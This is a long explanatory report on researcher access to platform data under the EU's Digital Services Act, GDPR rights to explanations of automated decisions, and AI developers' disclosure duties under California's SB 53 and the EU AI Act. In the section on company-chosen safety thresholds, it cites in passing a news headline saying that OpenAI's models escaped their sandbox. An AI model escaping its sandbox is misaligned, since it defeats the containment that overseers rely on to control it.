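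In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the figures in a dataset Facebook had given researchers did not match the company's published report on its most viewed content. Facebook admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer from their activity, and apologised for what it called a technical error. Anyone who had used the American data to estimate how much political news a typical user saw had studied only the more political half. Giglietto found the fault because Facebook happened to have published the report. Researchers could hardly have found it from the dataset alone, because the noise in the data would have hidden small discrepancies and they had no access to the full records.

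Meta's studies of the 2020 US election went further. Outside academics designed experiments with Meta's staff, published their plans in advance and had the final say over the main papers' content. Meta's employees handled the raw data. In one experiment, which Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023, about 23,000 Facebook users saw either a chronological feed or the usual ranked feed for three months. People with the chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Many readers took the increase in untrustworthy content as evidence that the ranking algorithm protects people from misinformation.

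Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking algorithm in the middle of the experiment, so everyone in the comparison group received the changed feed instead of the usual one. Meta made the change after the November election to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Suppose that untrustworthy sources normally supply 6 in every 100 posts in the ranked feed, that the emergency changes cut this to 3, and that the chronological feed has 5. An experiment during the emergency would find more posts from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed than in the ranked feed, although in an ordinary month it would find fewer.

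Those numbers are invented, and the objection shows only that the experiment cannot settle whether the algorithm normally spreads more misinformation than a chronological feed. Meta had publicly announced its emergency measures in 2020, so the problem was not hidden data. But the company could change what the researchers were measuring during the study, and the published analysis did not account for the changes. Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project from inside, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but rejected it as a model for later studies, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

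Article 40 of the DSA is meant to give researchers a right to platform data, so that access no longer depends on the company's permission. It has separate procedures for data that anyone can see on a platform and for data that only the company holds.

### Public data, and the cases against X, Meta and TikTok

Under Article 40(12), a researcher who studies systemic risks in the EU can ask a platform directly for data that are already public, such as posts and the number of times people shared them. She could look at these one by one without anybody's help. The right matters because she may need two million of them, and platforms have made bulk collection expensive or forbidden it. National regulators play no part in the application, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. (Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish media regulator, and it matters more than its size suggests because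 most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.)

Platforms have interpreted this duty very differently. Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Approved researchers may still not get usable data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe TikTok's research interface, through which approved researchers download data, as mysteriously incomplete and buggy.

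On 5 December 2025 X became the first company to be fined under the Act. The Commission fined it €120 million for failing to give researchers access to public data and for two other breaches, which concerned its advertising archive and the blue ticks that it sold to users. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* sets out what the decision means for researchers. Charging for access unlawfully restricts research, particularly if the platform offers researchers no alternative. A platform may not reject researchers merely because they belong to no institution. It also may not reject them for living outside the EU, as X had done on supposed data protection grounds, though their research must concern risks in the EU.

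X challenged the decision in the General Court in February 2026. It also had to propose a remedy, and the Commission accepted its plan on 16 July, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission calls the plan an important step, but a better test will be whether X still rejects three quarters of applicants once the plan takes effect.

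On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that neither Meta nor TikTok gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*). A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company may answer, and it carries no fine. The investigation into TikTok's data access was still open in December 2025, when the Commission settled a separate case about the company's advertising archive (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*).

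The same announcement also accused Meta of making illegal content too hard to report, a process that took between 11 and 20 clicks. Meta settled that charge on 30 November 2026 by promising to cut the number to two (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*), but the findings on researcher access remained unresolved. This may be because clicks are easy to count, whereas the Commission and Meta would first have to agree on what counts as adequate data.

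### One request for TikTok's internal data

Public posts do not show how a platform ranked them, how many users reported them, or what the company's moderators did next. Researchers who want this information need non-public data under Article 40(4), and a national regulator must first approve both the researcher and the project. This procedure opened in late October 2025. The legal scholar Catalina Goanta and the computer scientist Anda Iamnitchi applied with a colleague on the first day, and their account describes how it works.

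A research team wanted to study Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which hidden payments to influencers and political live streams on TikTok seemed to have helped some candidates unfairly. Effects on elections are among the systemic risks that the Act names, and the Commission had already opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply. It also asked for non-public data, including posts that users had reported and moderators' internal guidelines.

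The researchers worked at two Dutch universities, so they applied through the Dutch regulator. It assessed the application and forwarded it to Ireland, where TikTok has its European base. Only the Irish regulator could decide, and the Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion. This surprised the applicants, who had expected Dutch administrative law to apply.

The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the time limit in the Commission's detailed rules. The team had not met five of the seven conditions.

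| Condition for access | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Proof was not in a language the Irish regulator accepts |
| Independence from commercial interests | Too little explanation |
| Disclosure of funding | Not among the failures |
| Data security, data protection and confidentiality | Not enough proof |
| Data and time frames necessary and proportionate | Not enough justification |
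| Contribution to understanding systemic risks in the EU | Not among the failures |
| Free publication of results | Unclear what the team would publish, given data protection |

The first failure was on proof of employment. Nobody doubted that the two researchers worked full-time at universities, but Ireland assesses documents only in English or Irish, and theirs were in neither. The other failures were more serious. The team had described its data security to the standard that had won its members research grants, but the regulator wanted much more. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating the application as a research proposal, when it is a request for an official decision that could be challenged in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, but admit that few researchers can easily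 reach all these people.

If the application had succeeded, the Irish regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request", a formal demand that specifies the data. TikTok could then have asked for changes within 15 days, but only if it did not have the data or if handing them over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It would have had to offer an alternative, such as letting the researchers read the moderators' guidelines on a supervised computer instead of handing them over. The regulator would have had another 15 days to accept the offer or insist on the original request, and TikTok could then have asked for mediation.

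Even a smooth application therefore takes about four months, and perhaps another month if the platform objects. The Romanian vote took place in November 2024, and 15 months later the team heard that it would have to start again. Such delays are tolerable for a study of how political money works on TikTok, but the process is too slow to help anyone stop interference in an election that is already under way.

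### How many requests have succeeded

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, most of them for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, nearly seven months after the procedure opened, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that nobody had yet obtained any data. A Commission official said that regulators were getting closer to granting access, but by mid-September they had still approved no application for non-public data, according to the lecture that Bruns reports.

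On the day the procedure for vetted access opened, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch announced that it was requesting data to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this study, but that is probably a misunderstanding, since the press release mentions only the request.

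After almost eleven months, regulators had approved no applications, but some were still under review. Regulators often go through several rounds of questions with an applicant before they consider approval. Early applicants also had little guidance. Goanta and Iamnitchi, whose application was rejected, applied before the Dutch and Irish regulators had published most of their guidance, and count this among their mistakes.

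Some obstacles will remain even once everyone knows the procedure. The Irish regulator handles most of the large platforms, so a backlog there delays researchers across Europe. A team that wants to compare TikTok with Instagram must apply separately for each. Applicants must also specify exactly which data they need from a company whose internal records they have never seen. Platforms have to publish data catalogues to help with this, but Weller described the catalogues as underdeveloped and highly superficial. She advised researchers to work out what data a platform must be recording to run its service, such as the results of experiments on new features, and to request that data.

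The stage at which a platform may object to a data request has hardly been tested. Until regulators approve applications, TikTok and Meta have no requests to contest, and nobody can know whether they will cooperate or dispute every item of data. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, but the X case suggests that this is slow. The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and imposed the fine two years later.

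### Privacy, trade secrets and the price of the safeguards

While the Commission was drafting the detailed rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. This is a fair reply to a company that claims outsiders can never be trusted with its data, but it does not show that sharing is safe. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic used a personality quiz to collect data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed the data to a political consultancy. Data on which self-harm videos a teenager watched, or which political posts a civil servant shared in private, could do more damage than anything in that collection.

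The conditions that defeated Goanta and Iamnitchi's application are the answer to this objection, and none of these safeguards existed when the personality quiz went online. The researcher must ask only for the data the project needs and show how she will protect it. The regulator can require her to work in a secure environment, where she analyses the data on a controlled computer and takes away only her results. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the Irish regulator must also weigh the platform's confidentiality and security concerns, and can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

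Trade secrets are a more ambiguous objection, because a company can use them to protect its business or to avoid embarrassment. Some secrecy also protects the public. If a study revealed exactly how many identical posts an account may send before TikTok treats it as a bot, spammers could stay just below the limit. But a platform could describe nearly anything about its ranking as commercially sensitive, including evidence that the ranking harms people. The Act leaves the decision to the regulator, and its preamble adds that a company's commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data that the research needs. Giving the regulator this decision is the main advance on Social Science One and the 2020 election studies, in which Facebook held the data and decided what to release.

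The safeguards also make the results harder to check. The researcher must publish her findings free of charge, but she cannot share the underlying data with anyone outside her team. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that this prevents other scientists from reproducing the work, and they suggest that research on the most sensitive data may need new forms of peer review. Giglietto found the error in Facebook's data by comparing two sets of figures. A scientist who doubts a future finding about TikTok will have to apply to the Irish regulator for the same data, meet the same seven conditions and wait for a decision.

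## Rights of individuals to see, explain and contest automated decisions

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask any organisation that holds data about her for a copy, and it normally has a month to reply. Unlike a researcher who wants TikTok's internal records, she does not need a regulator's approval. If a computer made an important decision about her, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 limits when an organisation may leave such decisions to a computer. Both articles apply to credit models, which the Digital Services Act does not cover.

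### A refused loan in Germany

A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in court papers as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to say which facts it had used or how much each one counted. It added that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions.

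That last point was a serious legal argument. Article 22 covers only a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15 guarantees an explanation of the logic only for such decisions. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA owed OQ no explanation. The lender might have owed her one but could not have given it, because it had received the score without the calculation behind it.

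The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this depends on a finding of fact. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A bank that gives the score less weight may fall outside the ruling, much as New York employers can avoid an audit by giving their hiring software less weight. Loan applicants cannot see how much weight the bank gives the score.

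The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. It has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on the contract or consent exception must let the person put their case to a human and contest the result. Credit scoring therefore remains possible, but the agency needs one of these exceptions and has to explain its scores.

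OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the regulator rejected her complaint in 2020. The CJEU ruled more than five years after her complaint. By then, SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

### What counts as an explanation

In the next case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The agency sent nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had already met its obligation.

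CK went back to court, where an expert listed what she would need: the data used, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To check that this information was accurate, she would also need other people's scores, calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated system worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, because the person could not follow either. For a credit profile, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell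 the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

Suppose a lender requires 600 points and an applicant has 570. Each extra €100 of monthly income adds 10 points, and each percentage point on her postcode's default rate, which is 8%, subtracts 10. The lender could truthfully tell her that either €300 more a month or a postcode with a default rate of 5% would have got her the loan. If it mentions only her income, its explanation is true, but she will not suspect that her postcode counted against her. The lender's duty to make clear which data it used should prevent that omission, provided somebody checks.

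The judges ruled that a company cannot have the final say on whether a trade secret justifies withholding an explanation. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges also held that a country cannot settle the matter in advance, as Austria had done with a law that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. CK might therefore get the expert's list of other people's scores, or a judge might examine it for her. But this protects only applicants who take their case to the regulator or court, not those who accept a company's first reply that the information is a trade secret.

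### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have been among the most determined users of these rights. Most of them worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because both companies control their drivers' data from the Netherlands. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange supported them.

Drivers in one case wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary, other drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and averaged their ratings. The Ola drivers asked about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and how Ola allocated trips.

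The drivers lost much of the first round. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the district court rejected most of their requests as not specific enough, and Uber said the court had confirmed that its dispatch system did not amount to automated decision-making. The drivers won on some points. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* reports that the court classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

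The appeal court went much further in April 2023. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* lists the decisions the court found to be automated, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and deactivating accounts. Uber had argued that its staff reviewed the deactivations, but the court called their review little more than symbolic. This matters for any company that has staff approve a computer's decisions, because a court can examine what those staff actually do. The judges ordered Uber to disclose the factors behind the deactivations and their relative weight, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold them.

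Six months later two of the drivers were back in court because Uber had told them more about the human review but nothing about the automated flags that triggered it. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* puts the penalty at €4,000 a day, with no cap. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model. Uber replied that trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts.

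The TechCrunch report *Uber still dragging its feet on algorithmic transparency, Dutch court finds* (2023) describes a third driver, who did get an explanation. Uber's software had flagged him because the ratio of cancelled rides for which he collected a fee to his total rides was too high. He also asked for the threshold, but the judge let Uber withhold it, accepting that drivers who knew it could commit fraud just below it without being flagged. The CJEU later suggested that an explanation of a credit decision could say what change would have altered the result. That sort of explanation would have come close to giving the driver the threshold.

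After years of litigation, one driver had learned the rule but not its threshold, and the other two had learned nothing about why the software flagged them. No court had yet considered whether any of the three had committed fraud.

### How companies answer ordinary requests

Few people have a union and lawyers to help them. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one person acts alone. Data brokers are companies that trade in information about people who are not their customers, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a right to see that information. A researcher living in California tried to send an access request to every data broker on the state's register. The paper also collected response rates from earlier studies.

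| Who received the requests | Law | Period studied | Share that responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 Californian data brokers | CCPA | 2024–2025 | 57% |
| 20 people-search websites | CCPA and GDPR | 2024 | 82–100% |
| 36 online tracking services | GDPR | 2018 | 58% |
| Common websites (six studies) | GDPR | 2016–2021 | 57–93% |
| Smartphone apps (three studies) | CCPA or GDPR | 2015–2023 | 55–83% |

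The studies covered different companies and used different methods, so the table cannot show whether one law works better than the other. Following up seems to help. *SoK* (2023), a review of the research, cites one study in which a reminder cut the share of companies that failed to comply to 20%.

A reply to a data request may be of little use. *GDPR* (2020), a study of 341 organisations, obtained no data from 36% of the websites it targeted. Those that dealt with the request took 16.4 days on average, but often sent files that were hard to interpret and came without a guide. Nearly half of them also had weaknesses in how they identified the requester or sent the data, which could expose a user's information to someone else. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (Pöhn and Gruschka, 2025) examined major online services in more detail and found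 none that met every requirement.

Most of this research measures whether people can get copies of their data, which is the easier part of Article 15. A company could do well on that measure and still refuse, as SCHUFA did, to tell anyone how it used the data.

### Newer rights in the EU, California and Colorado

Lawmakers have since written rights aimed more directly at AI. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a significant decision about them. High-risk systems include most credit scoring. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had a real say. But the duty to explain falls on the lender, which may know as little about the score as OQ's lender did, and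 Article 86 adds no right to have the decision changed. The article may also have little effect for now. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

Companies must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and health care, if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A company has to give notice before using the technology, explain its logic and the result to anyone who asks, and either let people opt out or, in many cases, let them appeal to a person. A decision falls outside the rules if a person who understands the output considers it along with other information and has the authority to overrule it. Many refused borrowers will probably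 fall outside the rules too, because federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws displace parts of the California Consumer Privacy Act, under which the rules were issued.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, included rights for rejected applicants to learn the main reasons for the decision, correct wrong data, and appeal with human review where feasible. In 2025 the legislature delayed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 it considered a narrower replacement that would start in January 2027. Applicants in Colorado therefore need to check which version applies before relying on these rights.

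### What one person's file cannot show

Even a prompt, honest and complete answer covers only one person's decision. In the earlier loan example, where the lender approved 60% of group A and 42% of group B, a refused applicant would have to compare her file with other people's to notice the gap.

Suppose ten applicants from each group compared their results. By the formula used earlier for discrimination audits, the margin of error on the gap between the groups would be about 43 points, while the true gap is 18. Cutting the margin to 9 points would take about 230 people from each group, nearly a quarter of everyone who applied. They would also have to be a random selection, but people who got their loan rarely ask why. If only refused applicants send in their files, nobody can calculate an approval rate from those files.

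In practice, few people ask to see the data companies hold about them. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) collected the figures that data brokers must publish under Californian law. Among brokers that reported them, the median was 10 requests a year to see what data the broker collected, compared with 30,265 requests not to sell data. Access requests are rare partly because most people have never heard of these companies, but *SoK* cites interviews in which even some large companies reported fewer than 100 a year. Brokers also make it harder to submit requests. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the request process at 250 brokers and found that 43% made it impossible to exercise every right the law grants.

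People who do ask for an explanation may find that it changes nothing. An applicant who learns that she was denied a loan because of her postcode can do little about it except move. Under Article 22 she may be able to have a person review the decision, but the reviewer can reach the same conclusion, and even if the reviewer reverses it, the model will still reject her neighbour's application. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that in California she generally cannot sue over a violation of her privacy rights unless it involves a data breach, and has to complain to the state agency instead.

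### Turning many requests into an audit

The best reply to these objections is that people can exercise their rights together. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this with 258 Uber drivers in Britain. The drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data from Uber and donated it to the study. Uber typically sent more than 40 files per request. The researchers cleaned and joined the files, removed names, and produced records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

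The main question was how pay had changed since 2023, when Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber had stopped showing drivers the fare and had forbidden them to ask passengers about it, but the files included the fares.

Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, consistent with its claim that its cut remained stable, but the median cut rose to 29%. This can happen when Uber takes a much smaller cut of some trips. For example, cuts of 29%, 29%, 29% and 13% average 25%. Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, and on some trips it kept more than half. Drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and including time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Of the 114 drivers with records covering both years, 93 earned less per hour.

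These results are more informative than anything a single driver could have found, but they don't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period. The 258 volunteers come from about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and may have joined because they were already unhappy with the company. Uber also decided what the files contained. For about a year from February 2022, the field that had recorded the passenger's fare stopped recording it, which left a gap in the analysis. The change coincided with Uber's response to a court ruling on drivers' employment status, so it may not have been an attempt to hide anything.

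Pay is also unusually well suited to study through pooled requests. Each driver contributed nearly 6,000 trips on average, so the researchers could compare the same people before and after the change, whereas a loan applicant contributes only one decision. The OpenSCHUFA project in Germany tried to investigate credit scores with pooled requests, but data collected this way lacks successful applicants. The lawyers' files in the Dutch student grant case had a similar bias.

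Somebody also has to organise the requests. A union can recruit members and pay lawyers, and a data trust can hold people's data and exercise their rights on their behalf. Worker Info Exchange did much of both. Binns and colleagues warn that getting answers often required complaints to regulators and legal representation, and that researchers should not take on such a project lightly. California's new state platform makes deletion requests much easier, because a resident can send a single request to every registered data broker. Brokers have had to honour these requests since August 2026. But the platform handles only deletion and opt-outs, so it doesn't give people any data to pool.

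Pooled data still don't force a company to change. Binns and colleagues report that Worker Info Exchange is using their findings in its campaigns, but not that Uber has changed drivers' pay. Uber began showing drivers its average weekly cut in December 2024, though an average hides the differences between trips found in the audit. A representative action, in which one organisation sues for many people, could create consequences for the company. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a non-profit complain or go to court for people who authorise it, and lets EU countries allow this without anyone's authorisation. The SCHUFA judgment strengthens such cases, since a company can breach Article 22 even if no individual has objected. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court can also demand to see what the company calls a trade secret. That could include other people's scores, which refused applicants could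 not get through their own requests.

### The proposal to restrict access requests

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs. One clause in the draft would let an organisation refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right for purposes other than protecting her data. Another would make it easier to automate decisions about contracts, even where a human could have made them.

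None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken the data rights of every worker in the EU.

Some limit is defensible, since answering requests costs money and people may use them only to put pressure on an opponent in a dispute. But the clause could also catch workers who pool their data to find out how a platform pays them. The Amsterdam district court, which otherwise gave the drivers little, held that using personal data for collective bargaining was not an abuse of the right. Under the Commission's wording, a platform could ask a court to decide that question again.

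## Public disclosure and self-assessment by AI developers

Anyone can read what a company publishes, whereas an access request informs only the person who makes it. In theory, the company publishes facts about its system, outsiders compare them with its promises or with competitors' disclosures, and someone with power over the company acts on the comparison. For example, a city might buy a different chatbot, a newspaper might run a story, or a regulator might open an investigation.

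Disclosure can also give lawmakers evidence for later rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a review of California's law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe the dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. The approach and its slogan come from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). (Some contributors to the Carnegie review have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives companies' reports.)

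### Restaurant grades and pollution registers

Disclosure has a longer record in other fields. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after grading began, hygiene scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Their study became a standard argument for disclosure. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the illness data and found that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began. Admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen anyway as the outbreak ended, and they found no good evidence that the grades had prevented illness.

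In a 2012 study of ten jurisdictions, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A grade. In New York, a good score did not reliably predict how clean the restaurant would be at a later inspection.

The American register of toxic releases has a better record. Factories must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. James Hamilton found that companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures were first published, in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. But companies measure their own pollution for these reports, and when Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from air monitors, some of the large reported cuts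 did not match the readings.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when it fits into decisions people already make. People need the facts in a usable form when they are choosing, and the company has to notice and respond when their choices change. A diner can see a B on the door and walk away, and an investor can compare pounds of lead. The San Diego grades and the air monitors suggest that somebody also has to make sure the grade or figure is right.

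### What developers must publish and file

California's SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with New York's RAISE Act, which New York amended to follow SB 53's template. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

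| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same | Summary of the training data |
| Filed with officials | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Incident reports within 72 hours; statement of who owns the company | Technical documentation on request; serious incidents, for the most capable models |
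| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws centre on the safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it will do if so. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The report on each new model must summarise the developer's assessments of these risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and why.

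The public gets less information in the EU than in California, but officials can get more. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documents and test the model. Californian officials receive summaries, and SB 53 assigns no one to check that a developer follows its framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, though Illinois will from 2028.

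The legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped public disclosure of assessments of models used only inside the company. $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

### When companies choose the yardstick

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so violating it can now be illegal. But the developer also decides what the framework requires. Suppose two companies test whether their models can break into well-defended computer networks. Company A's framework forbids release if the model succeeds in more than 10% of trials, and company B's sets the limit at 50%. Both models succeed in 30% of trials, and both companies release them. Only company A has broken the law, although the models are equally dangerous.

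Company A can avoid the problem next time by raising its limit to 50%, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Some companies have moved in this direction. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger thresholds. The duty to publish at least lets a legislature see where companies weaken or abandon voluntary promises under competition.

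Outsiders have begun to use the frameworks as the law intended. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had compared OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's published framework. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level, and the group alleged that the company had not kept its commitments for such a model. OpenAI disputes this. The group could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published both the commitments and the rating. It could not find out what OpenAI had done internally or impose a penalty. Six months later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was still "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to Mission Local (2026).

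On 18 November 2026 a report for California's governor recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Companies A and B would then face the same limit. But the government would need to know whether to set that limit at 10% or 50%, and SB 53 was meant to produce that knowledge.

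### High-risk systems that assess themselves in all but name

The EU has gone further towards common standards in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. The AI Act sets the requirements, which cover data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. But in most cases the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, decides whether the system meets them.

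A firm that sells credit-scoring software, for example, would test the software, write the technical documentation, sign a declaration that the product conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the software before a bank starts using it, though national authorities can demand the documentation afterwards. Outside examination is required mainly for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. A provider can also conclude that a system used for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt.

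The Act's preamble explains that legislators limited the role of professional certifiers, at least initially, because the certifiers had too little experience with AI. Self-assessment is also common for ordinary products in the EU, including most toys. But a regulator can buy a toy and test whether its eyes come off and could choke a child, whereas it would need a lender's records to find a gap in approval rates like the one in the earlier example.

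These self-assessments have no track record yet. The EU has postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### What companies disclose when nobody checks

Voluntary disclosures give some idea of what companies prefer to leave out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each developer on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, such as whether the company reveals where it got the training data, how much computing power it used and how many people use the model. A company earns a point for each fact it discloses, however unflattering, so a high score does not mean the model is safe.

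The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit the information themselves, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 41, so a large part of the rise came from researchers asking directly and publishing a ranking. The fall may reflect both the changed criteria and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the models' effects.

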